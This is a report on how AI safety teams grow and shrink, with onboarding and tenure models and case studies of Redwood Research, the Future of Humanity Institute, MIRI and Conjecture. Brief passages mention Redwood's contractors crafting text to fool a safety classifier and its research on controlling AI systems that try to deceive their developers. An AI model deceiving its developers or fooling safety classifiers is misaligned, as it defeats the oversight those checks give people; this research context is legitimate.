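# How AI safety teams and organizations grow, and what fast hiring does to them

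## What happens when a research group hires quickly

AI safety is the work of reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from people using a model to build weapons to a model acting against its developers' intentions. A safety team is a group whose main job is this work. Some safety teams are part of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others belong to governments, like Britain's AI Security Institute, or are independent nonprofits, like METR, which tests what models can do. Their staff run experiments on models, study how neural networks work internally (interpretability), look for ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage, or work on policy.

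In 2022 a typical safety team had a handful of researchers. Some teams now employ hundreds, and a few grew that large within two or three years. Others hired fast and then had to cut back. A larger group can do more research, but existing staff have to find and train the new people. A group also works differently when most of its members are new and weren't there for last year's failed experiments.

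### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimates in two counts that the AI safety field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two people working half time count as one FTE.

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) listed organizations and estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages, questions to employees, publication records and LinkedIn. He counted 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance, policy and similar research, then rounded the total of 363 up to 400, with a range of 140 to 761. Most organizations on the list had ten researchers or fewer. More than a quarter of the technical researchers were in a single row of 80 people marked "Other", which included independent researchers, students and participants in training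 programs.

The second count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is longer, listing 67 active technical organizations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500. McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and research output, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess.

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but some of that comes from a change in what McAleese counted. The 2022 figure was for researchers, while the 2025 list includes campaign groups such as PauseAI (20 FTEs) and ControlAI (10). The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a university institute with a broad remit, went from 4 to 25. The 2025 list also has no "Other" row, which lowers its total by leaving out most independent researchers and students.

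The figures for the frontier labs are the shakiest. The 2025 list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which is fewer than OpenAI had on the 2022 list. Readers found these numbers low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that the list covers only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and that it might well be too low, since the labs had grown quickly and many of their staff do some safety work alongside other things. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up with each revision, and suggested that the current count could be short by 50 to 100%. Part of the upward revision has a duller cause. The 2025 model gives every organization its present size from the year of its founding, so that Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the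 early years and flattens the curve, which means that the growth rate McAleese fits to technical staff, 21% a year, is probably too low. (The 2022 model started every organization at zero and gave 28%.)

Newer counts of people cover only parts of the field. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to the summary, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three. The summary gives no counting method or definition of a safety role, so the tally may well include people who screen for misuse or write policy. Still, McAleese counted only 105 people at these labs, including governance staff. Replacing McAleese's figure with Olson's would bring the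 whole field to nearly 1,400. The 80,000 Hours guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* is closer to McAleese's total, putting the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000".

The number of AI safety papers has grown faster than the number of AI safety researchers. For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how rarely safety research deals with racial harm, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Only 34 of the papers from 2020 were mainly about AI safety, compared with 1,282 (6.4%) of those from 2025. That is a 38-fold rise, while the conferences roughly tripled in size. McAleese's 2022 post cites an estimate of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, which would make the rise in researchers about twelvefold. Different people made the two estimates, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that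 a lot of safety research now comes from authors who would never appear on a list of safety organizations, and that the 1,100 figure is more likely too low than too high.

### What a new person costs at first

Onboarding load is the working time that existing staff spend recruiting, training and supervising new people. A small formula shows when it matters. Suppose a group has E experienced staff and takes on H newcomers. Each newcomer produces a fraction p of an experienced person's normal output and uses up a fraction m of one experienced person's time. The experienced staff have E − Hm left for their own work, the newcomers contribute Hp, and so

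output = E + H(p − m).

Hiring lowers output for as long as m is bigger than p.

A hypothetical group of 20 hires 10 people. Measured against one experienced member's output, let p be what each new hire produces and m be what existing staff lose by helping each one. In the first months p might be 0.2 and m 0.3, so the group's output is 20 + 10 × (0.2 − 0.3) = 19, slightly less than before, while its payroll has gone up by half. Later, with p at 0.8 and m at 0.1, output is 27.

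On these numbers, the dip is small. The group loses a quarter of a person-year of work over three months at 19, and makes that up in about two weeks at 27. The worry about fast hiring comes mostly from effects this calculation leaves out.

The average doesn't show how supervision is divided among experienced staff. Ten hires at m = 0.3 take up the full time of three people. If all 20 experienced staff share the work equally, each gives up 15% of the week. If it falls on only five research leads, meaning people who can set a research direction and supervise others in it, each gives up 60%. That is worse than losing three people's worth of ordinary work, because everyone else depends on the leads to choose problems and to notice when a project is failing.

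Many safety organizations seem to be in roughly this position. MATS Research, which runs a training program for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior people. Each senior person could mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring got worse, and having money to hire did not help. Organizations responded by becoming extremely selective and looking for people who needed almost no supervision. In the formula, this means hiring only where m is close to zero from the start. These are impressions from interviews, and nobody measured p or m. MATS also has a stake in the subject because its business is supplying junior researchers, but a shortage of senior people is not a self-serving complaint for it to report.

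Being selective also takes staff time, since m has to include the hours spent on applicants who are turned down. Many organizations therefore rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust and on fellowships, in which a candidate works with a mentor for some months before any job offer. Fellowships move part of the onboarding earlier and put some of it on someone else's budget. But organizations told MATS Research that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

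A group can also reduce m by leaving newcomers to work on their own. Then p rises more slowly, and newcomers spend some of their time on directions that an hour's conversation would have ruled out.

Software engineers have known a version of this problem since the 1970s. Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 mainframes, and the project ran late even as IBM added more people. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated what people now call Brooks's law, which he admitted was a gross oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Training newcomers takes time from the people doing the work, somebody has to divide the work again, and each extra person adds to the communication needed.

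Brooks's law is also about projects with a deadline. It gives a research group that plans to exist for ten years no reason to stay small, because the group can wait for p to overtake m. The law applies when a safety team has to finish testing a model before its release in six weeks and hires people to help, because the new hires will mostly slow the work until the seventh week.

### Why shared context gets harder to keep

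Shared context is the knowledge of past results, reasons and priorities that colleagues can assume they have in common. In a group of ten, people build it with almost no deliberate effort, through conversations over lunch. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from 10 people to 100 increases the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110.

A group of 100 people has 4,950 possible working relationships, too many to keep up, so it splits into teams. If there are ten teams of ten and the team leads also talk to one another, 10 × 45 + 45 = 495 pairs stay in regular contact, a tenth of the total. The other 90% of pairs have no regular channel between them, so one team learns from another's failed experiment only if a lead passes the lesson on or somebody writes it down. A small group can do without written records of its decisions, but if it doesn't get into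 the habit of keeping them as it grows, it will repeat its own mistakes.

Fast growth makes this harder in a second way, because shared context takes time to acquire and hardly anyone in a fast-growing group has been there long. If headcount grows at a constant continuous rate r and nobody leaves, the people who have been there longer than some time t are those who were on the staff t ago, and they make up a fraction e^(−rt) of today's headcount. Median tenure, the length of service that half of current staff exceed, is the t at which this fraction is one half. That gives t = ln 2 / r, which is also the time the group takes to double. A group that doubles every year therefore has a median tenure of one year. For a group that triples every year, it is ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

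Departures shorten median tenure further if the group replaces the people who leave and keeps growing at the same rate, r. If people leave at a continuous rate a, regardless of how long they have been there, the median becomes ln 2 / (r + a). The same reasoning gives the newcomer share, the fraction of staff who have been in the organization for less than a year.

| Growth in headcount per year | Newcomer share, no departures | Median tenure, no departures | Median tenure if a fifth of staff leave each year |
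|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 37 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 33% | 21 months | 13 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 50% | 12 months | 9 months |
| 200% (tripling) | 67% | 7.6 months | 6.3 months |

A group that stays the same size and loses a fifth of its people each year has a median tenure of about three years. Real groups hire in bursts, and newcomers often leave at different rates from longer-serving staff, so the table is only a guide to what to expect. Anthropic, which went from a few founders to more than 5,000 staff, is an obvious case to check against the table. If the field grew by 40% a year after 2022, about half the people in it in 2025 had been there for two years or less.

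The growth rate also affects how much onboarding reduces output. In the example above, the dip was short because the group hired once and stopped. Suppose instead that the group triples every year, and that newcomers spend six months at p = 0.2 and m = 0.3 before they count as fully experienced. At any moment, 42% of the staff are in their first six months. A group of 30 then has about 17 experienced people and 13 newcomers, and produces as much as 16 experienced people would. The same 30 people would produce as much as 20 if the group doubled every year, and as much as 30 if it had stopped hiring six months earlier. The fast-growing group still triples its output each year, but for as long as it grows at that rate, it produces only about half as much per person as it would with a fully experienced staff.

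### Who the new people are

Role mix means the proportions of research leads, researchers, engineers, managers, policy staff and operations staff in a group, and the ratio of junior to senior people. It rarely stays constant through fast growth, because some of these people are much easier to find than others. For example, a group of 20 with four research leads has four other staff per lead. If it hires 20 more people and only one is a lead, that number rises to seven because of who applied, without anyone having decided on it.

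MATS Research sorts research staff by what they contribute. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "connectors" open up new lines, and "amplifiers" manage projects and get results to people who can use them. Most technical organizations in the interviews wanted iterators, but most also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI systems would take over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Interviewees reported that senior engineers already got more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who tended to accept bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. Where that holds, the tools lower p for a junior hire (relative to an experienced colleague) and raise m. The interviews are a year old, though, and the tools have changed a good deal since.

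Frontier labs also split safety work between staff who do research and staff who build the results into products. The product work includes, for example, making a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research found that labs fill these product roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. A safety team that grows through such transfers should need less onboarding than one that hires the same number of people from outside, though the transferred engineers may bring a product team's habits.

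When a research group hires managers and operations staff, the share of researchers falls. That isn't a bad sign in itself. If a manager takes over hiring and scheduling from five research leads, the time this frees is worth more than the manager's salary.

### When growth counts as a success

Whether growth worked is best judged by considering a team's output, retention and purpose together, once the new hires have had time to become useful. Headcount alone isn't enough, because a team may double in size and do less of the work it was set up to do, and another may choose to stay at 25 people and do very well.

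Growth has succeeded if the group then produces more of the work it exists to do, has kept most of the people it needs, and still does what its founders set it up to do. Growth has stalled if the group wanted to grow and could not, or if headcount rose but output did not. Stalls can have causes other than onboarding. MATS Research heard of larger organizations that had people free to supervise new staff but could not get the posts approved. A reversal, or contraction, is a loss of people or functions that the group does not replace, whether through layoffs, a wave of resignations, closure or the transfer of staff to other work. A hiring freeze, when an organization chooses not to hire or is not allowed to, can be a stall, the start of a contraction or just a temporary pause.

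Output is the hardest of these to measure. McAleese's 2022 post includes a calculation in which output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. It uses Lotka's law, an old regularity in publishing by which the number of authors with X articles is C/X^n, where C is the number of authors with a single article. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, figures that fit six months of posts on a research forum, about 80 people wrote one post, 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. Doubling C doubles every term, so twice as many researchers write twice as many posts. This assumes that newcomers are spread between prolific and occasional authors in the same proportions as existing researchers, and fast hiring puts that assumption in doubt. McAleese also warns that more posts need not mean faster progress. Publications are a poor measure for teams in governments and labs, because much of their work goes into unpublished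 tests and internal advice.

The effect of departures depends on who leaves as well as how many. If two people leave a group of 40 in a year, its annual attrition (the share of staff who leave) is only 5%. But if those two were among its four research leads, the group has lost half its capacity to supervise, and its next round of hiring will go worse than the last.

A safety team can keep its name, budget and nearly all its staff while its work drifts from long-term research to whatever the next product launch requires. Headcount would not reveal this change, so one has to compare what team members spend their weeks on with what they did before the team grew.

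## Redwood Research: fast growth, layoffs and a smaller team

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does technical AI safety research. It began in mid-2021 with about six people and a plan to double its technical staff every six months. A year later it had about 20 people, and by late 2023 it had four. It has since grown again, but more slowly. Its leaders have been open about what they think they got wrong.

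### A plan to double every six months

Nate Thomas was Redwood's first chief executive and Buck Shlegeris its chief technology officer. Much of the inside history comes from Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined at the end of 2021. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in mid-2025, they recall that the founders had been working on something else and decided to switch to experiments on AI safety. Very few places did such work then. Money was plentiful. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and sends many people into AI safety, was gaining members, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of its biggest donors, was near its peak. The founders also thought they would learn to manage a large number of safety researchers faster than others would. Shlegeris now calls the growth target "ambitious and foolish".

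An organization that doubles every six months quadruples every year and grows from six people to 96 in two years. At that rate, three-quarters of the staff have been there for less than a year, and median tenure is six months.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had almost no track record, and another $10 million in 2022. Including $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Redwood had received just over $21 million by March 2023. About a third of that went to Constellation, a large shared office that Redwood ran for several AI safety and effective altruism organizations, which left about $14 million for its own work. The FTX Future Fund had promised another $6.6 million, but FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Redwood never got the money.

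Redwood recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism movement. Few of its researchers had much experience in machine learning, and the one with the most had spent four years at OpenAI. Redwood also ran a training program, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which first brought about 40 participants to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive study and was later held a second time. Shlegeris had learned web programming at a coding bootcamp when he was 19 and wanted to recreate the experience. He thinks perhaps most of the participants now work on AI safety, but that many of them would have done so anyway.

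Redwood's training and recruiting also benefited other organizations. By spring 2023, three employees of ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and two people on trial periods there had come through Redwood's programs. Redwood itself gained Greenblatt, who had come to write teaching material for the bootcamp and help teach it.

### Two changes of direction

In its first project, Redwood tried to make a language model completely reliable in one narrow respect. The model continued snippets of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for text that would fool the classifier, and Redwood then trained the classifier on what they found, a method known as adversarial training. Redwood wanted a system with no failures that anyone could find, but failures still turned up in random samples.

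Everyone at Redwood worked on this project at first, and more people joined over the first six months. The first write-up made the results sound better than they were, and after complaints Redwood published an apology and a more careful account. Shlegeris connects this episode with hiring. Redwood was competing for recruits with the newly founded Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was overselling itself to candidates, and he felt he had to project the same strength. He now thinks Redwood should have held to very high standards of accuracy and attracted people who cared about those standards.

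In late 2021 Redwood's leaders judged that the project was going well and split the group in two. Shlegeris now thinks that judgment was premature. One half continued with adversarial training, and the other took up interpretability. Anthropic had shared promising unpublished results on interpretability, and Shlegeris thought the subject suited his mathematical strengths.

The interpretability half of Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a method for scoring how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. Existing explanations from the field got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt was studying how very small language models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found many small rules, with layers of corrections to them, and no simple way to write them down. By the end of 2022, he and Shlegeris doubted that interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Shlegeris now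 says Redwood should not have worked on it at all.

Redwood lost staff each time it changed direction, because it had hired them for the work it was giving up. Some employees who were keen on interpretability left when the leaders lost faith in it. Everyone working on adversarial training left too, mostly because the project was not going well. Shlegeris says many of these departures were partly the employee's wish and partly his own. He would offer someone a way to try to make the job work, but add that he was not very optimistic. Redwood's critics described several rounds of substantial layoffs during the same period, along with other attrition.

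About 10 people had left Redwood by March 2023. Its research staff had varied between 6 and 15 over the previous two years, so if the average was about 10, attrition was above 50% a year. Researchers often have to abandon a line of work. A group of four may only need to start another project, but Redwood had to find new work for a dozen people, many of whom had joined to do the old work and had been there for less than a year.

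### REMIX

Redwood took in its largest group of junior people just as its leaders were losing confidence in the research. REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a short period around the end of 2022. Participants applied Redwood's methods to small projects of their own. During a week's break in December, Shlegeris wondered whether the whole approach made sense. Greenblatt says the leaders had already become much more pessimistic before the program began.

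People who spoke to Redwood's critics said that many REMIX projects had too little mentoring and failed in ways that someone more experienced could have foreseen. The critics also questioned why Redwood had run the program when it intended to drop this line of research within about six months.

The complaint about mentoring comes from private conversations, but it is plausible. If each participant took up 30% of an experienced person's time, as in the earlier onboarding example, 40 participants would have needed 12 full-time supervisors. Redwood had 10 to 15 researchers in total, many of them new to research, and they had their own projects to run.

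### The anonymous critique and Thomas's reply

The critique appeared online at the end of March 2023. Its authors stayed anonymous, saying that giving their names would be professionally unwise. They described themselves as one senior and one junior technical AI safety researcher, along with others who had spent a lot of time in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. They had shown Redwood a draft, and they warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

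The critics argued that Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, published too little of its work and produced too little for the money. Two of its papers had been accepted at conferences. They estimated that $4 million to $8 million over two years would have been enough for the same research, and that 25% to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone on scaling up projects before it had a clear research agenda. They gave little basis for either figure.

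The critics also said Redwood had treated some of its staff badly. They had heard of stressful work trials that lasted several months (up to four), frequent burnout, and managers who let people go with little warning. Redwood had offered unpaid leave to some struggling staff, but the critics believed this support might have been inconsistent.

Another anonymous writer, who claimed to have worked at Redwood, replied that the account of sudden dismissals matched their own experience. Outsiders could not check any of this. The critics themselves said Redwood was already changing who managed its researchers and starting to give people two months' notice or feedback before dismissing them.

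Thomas replied under his own name and agreed with a good deal of the critique. He wrote that Redwood's most important mistake so far had been trying to scale up too quickly. He believed this had led to other organizational mistakes and put stress on inexperienced managers. He felt bad that it had contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time at Redwood.

Thomas thought the group had grown too quickly, partly because it didn't have an extremely clear idea of what kind of research output it wanted, and so had no tested organization it could trust to produce it. He expected that with fewer staff, each person would get better management and researchers would have more room to develop.

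Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had raised concerns about this with Thomas several times. Karnofsky was also on Redwood's board. Thomas did not say whether they raised them before or after the second $10 million.

He said he had gone ahead because the field seemed confusing in many ways, and he worried about setting an unrealistically high standard of clarity for Redwood to meet before it could grow. Waiting might have meant learning more slowly and denying people the chance to contribute. By 2023 he thought this reasoning was wrong and called the decision "an unforced error".

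The reasoning had some merit, since a group often finds out what it is good at only by trying things, but Redwood could have done that with six people. Shlegeris now wishes it had started with a one-month project and assumed that its first attempt would be poor. The hiring also gave people opportunities, but about 10 of those who got one had left within two years.

Thomas disputed two points about the research. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output, well ahead of the interpretability paper that the critics had praised most. He accepted that the adversarial training team had made important mistakes but denied that it had failed to understand its field, saying it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting. One reader noticed that his reply did not address the shortage of senior researchers or the critics' concerns about close personal ties between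 Redwood's leaders and its main funder.

Other readers defended Redwood more strongly. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised it, objected that the critics' method would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years, because failures always seem obvious afterwards. He also rated Shlegeris above most people with doctorates in machine learning, which led some of the critics to revise their opinion of Shlegeris. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the critics' comparison of Redwood's work with his was unfair.

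Later events support Steinhardt's view on the choice of problem. Anthropic went on to build broadly similar robust classifiers, and Greenblatt regrets that Redwood did not build them first. But Redwood's paper had little influence on Anthropic's work, which suggests that the problem was how Redwood carried out the project.

### From 20 people to two, and back to 12

Thomas had hoped for a smaller and more stable team, but Redwood kept shrinking. The available counts do not all cover the same staff:

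| Date | Size | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | All staff |
| October 2021 | 10 | All staff |
| Mid-2022 | About 20 | Staff and interns, many of them part-time or temporary |
| March 2023 | 10 | Researchers, including people on work trials |
| Late 2023 | 4 | Full-time staff |
| Some time later | 2 | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | Full-time employees |

In 2023 a new project again had more people than it could use. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the hard part was working out what to study, and extra staff didn't help much. Thomas and Shlegeris had come to think Redwood was too large, and Greenblatt, whose influence was growing, was even less keen on a large staff.

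The leaders then considered closing Redwood and taking jobs at AI companies, where they thought they could put their ideas into practice. Employees wanted to know how secure their jobs were, and the jobs were not secure at all. This insecurity discouraged people from joining, and the leaders were in no hurry to hire. They eventually decided to keep Redwood going.

The new staff joined to write, run small experiments and supervise fellows from MATS, the training program. Shlegeris is now chief executive, according to Redwood's staff profile *Buck Shlegeris*, and Greenblatt is chief scientist, according to Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt*. In mid-2025 they planned to expand Redwood somewhat over the following six months. Redwood has a careers page for technical and operations staff, and it refers people who want a fellowship to MATS or to Constellation's Astra program. Other organizations now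 do some of the selection and training that Redwood once attempted through its own bootcamps.

### What the smaller team produced

In *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood Research describes its later work as researching how to keep AI systems under control even when they try to deceive their developers, and advising companies and governments on that risk.

The first paper on control took two or three people at a time about four months, or less than one person-year. The adversarial training project used roughly three person-years in its first six months alone, and Shlegeris considers its effect on the field slight. The control paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and AI companies have built on it. Greenblatt then got most of the main results of another well-known paper, written with Anthropic, in about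 six weeks of focused work, although finishing it took much longer.

So the smaller team produced more per person, and probably more in total. It is harder to say how much of this was due to its size. By then Shlegeris and Greenblatt had two more years of experience, much of it gained from the projects that failed. The models they studied were better, and Shlegeris thinks they were lucky to find a problem so easy to set up. They are also the two who stayed, and people who left might give a different account.

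Greenblatt believes that projects often go faster when one or two people own nearly everything, because nobody has to wait for anyone else. Shlegeris only partly agrees, because having several people work in parallel saved time on the control paper. Small teams can also be slow. A later Redwood paper took 16 or 17 months, roughly four times as long as the control paper. For some of that time, only one person worked on it full time. Others came and went, and many of them had little experience.

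Shlegeris's main advice, which is close to what Thomas wrote in 2023, is that a group should work out what it wants to do and what it wants to be good at before it hires a lot of people. He does not think a larger Redwood was bound to fail. Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, two experienced safety researchers, had talked seriously about joining, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris believes the larger staff would have worked far better with either of them, partly because Perez would have pushed for short projects and quick publication. Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now and would have had to insist on his right opinions and keep quiet about his wrong ones.

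## Hiring freezes and cutbacks at the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Conjecture

Unlike Redwood, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, could not decide for itself how large to be. The faculty it belonged to stopped it from hiring in 2020, when it had plenty of money, and the university closed it in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, nearly doubled its research staff and then gave up on the research it had hired them to do. Conjecture, a London company, grew from 4 employees to at least 22 and then failed to raise the money it needed to keep growing.

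### The freeze at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, with three years of funding. Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, brought in donors. FHI's main funders gave it about £4.4 million between 2005 and 2016, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy alone granted it £13.3 million.

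The Future of Humanity Institute grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, not counting interns and visitors. The staff had formed largely independent teams on AI governance, biological risks and other subjects, and a new Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years at the institute.

FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. The Faculty of Philosophy handled FHI's appointments and had little administrative capacity for them. According to Sandberg, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions.

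A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because it employed people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of these people. Short contracts normally let the institute take a chance on unusual people, since firing anyone at Oxford is close to impossible. But if contracts last two and a half years on average, 40% of them run out each year. If 70% of those people then leave, the institute loses 28% of its original staff each year even if nobody resigns, and a group of 40 falls to about 23 in 18 months. The true rate was probably different, because FHI had a strong reason to keep more people once it couldn't replace them, and some of its senior staff had been there for a decade or more.

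FHI also lost its largest team in 2021, when the AI governance group left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions. The group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is still a separate organization. Ough reports that FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022. Sandberg writes that FHI lost lead researchers and especially junior ones because of the freeze, and that many of the junior researchers did well elsewhere.

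The administrators were under strain too. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost a chance to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, was offered philanthropic money that would have paid for outside software engineers, among other things, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult.

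### Why Oxford closed FHI

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university meant the freezes to throttle FHI. Their account is hard to check against the university's, because the head of the faculty declined to be interviewed and the university has said almost nothing. In Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, a spokesperson says only that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and decided to close the institute after doing so.

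FHI was an awkward fit for its university. It had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI, a former assistant director told Ough, valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI's staff also irritated the university in small ways. They used Gmail instead of the required Outlook, traveled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which left the faculty to pay the bill.

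Some of the trouble came from FHI's own management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he also shared with staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics. He also thinks it partly failed to replace its early informal structure as it grew, a need he considers well known to managers outside academia.

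The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote. That suggests the faculty could tolerate this kind of institute and that better relations might have saved FHI, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the Global Priorities Institute also asked for less. A contributor to the online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compared Oxford to a coral reef with many nooks for unusual fish, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

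In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, because a critic was about to publish it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone but him, as its director. This made FHI's situation worse, but the hiring freeze was already more than two years old. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it, not because of the email.

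Senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute considered three solutions: hiring a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving Oxford altogether. They were reluctant to leave because they valued the association with Oxford. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

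### MIRI stops its main research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, co-founded MIRI in 2000. MIRI could hire whomever it liked. In 2017 it began a new line of research and announced that it wanted about ten more research staff within two years. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that it had added eight and that a ninth would arrive in February, for a research team of 20. It planned to add ten more by the end of 2021.

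Growing from 11 researchers to 20 in a little over two years is about 35% a year, far slower than Redwood's plan. MIRI also got to know people before hiring them. Most of its recruits came through workshops for computer scientists that lasted four and a half days, and it ran eight of these in 2019. (The person to contact with questions was Buck Shlegeris, later of Redwood.)

In its 2017 research, MIRI tried to find a new basis for building AI whose goals people could control, without relying on the kind of machine learning behind today's models. Much of the work was written in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and MIRI kept most of it private. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, admitted in late 2019 that progress had been slower than he expected. But he sensed that it was steady, and MIRI remained optimistic that more staff would speed it up.

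A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because so little of the work is public. MIRI did not blame the new hires or the burden of training them, and I see no obvious reason to blame either at this pace of growth.

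The new hires did make the change of direction harder. MIRI had recruited people for a very unusual research program, and some left because they were particularly suited to the work it was giving up. Others tried to rescue parts of that work or moved to different experiments. MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022.

In 2023 MIRI changed course again. Its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, but the launch of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen, according to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It prioritized policy and communication, probably ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive around the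 same time, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

Lisa, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers, and technical arguments aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI labs.

The Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, stayed the same size through the 2020 changes but left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that separation made more sense. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussions about the team's future, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in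 the first half of the year. In August he still had no funding.

Meanwhile, MIRI spent much of 2024 recruiting and training new staff, mainly for communications and for a technical governance team, which studies questions such as how to monitor a worldwide halt. By late 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time people, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026. Although MIRI had built itself around technical researchers, it planned to spend more on outreach ($3.2 million) than on research ($2.3 million, most of it for governance).

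### Conjecture's year of fast hiring

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company Conjecture in late 2021 to do alignment research and sell products. It raised about $10 million from venture capitalists in 2022. Most of its mid-2023 staff had joined in 2022. If all of its growth to 22 people happened in 2022, at least 18 of them had been there for less than a year when 2022 ended.

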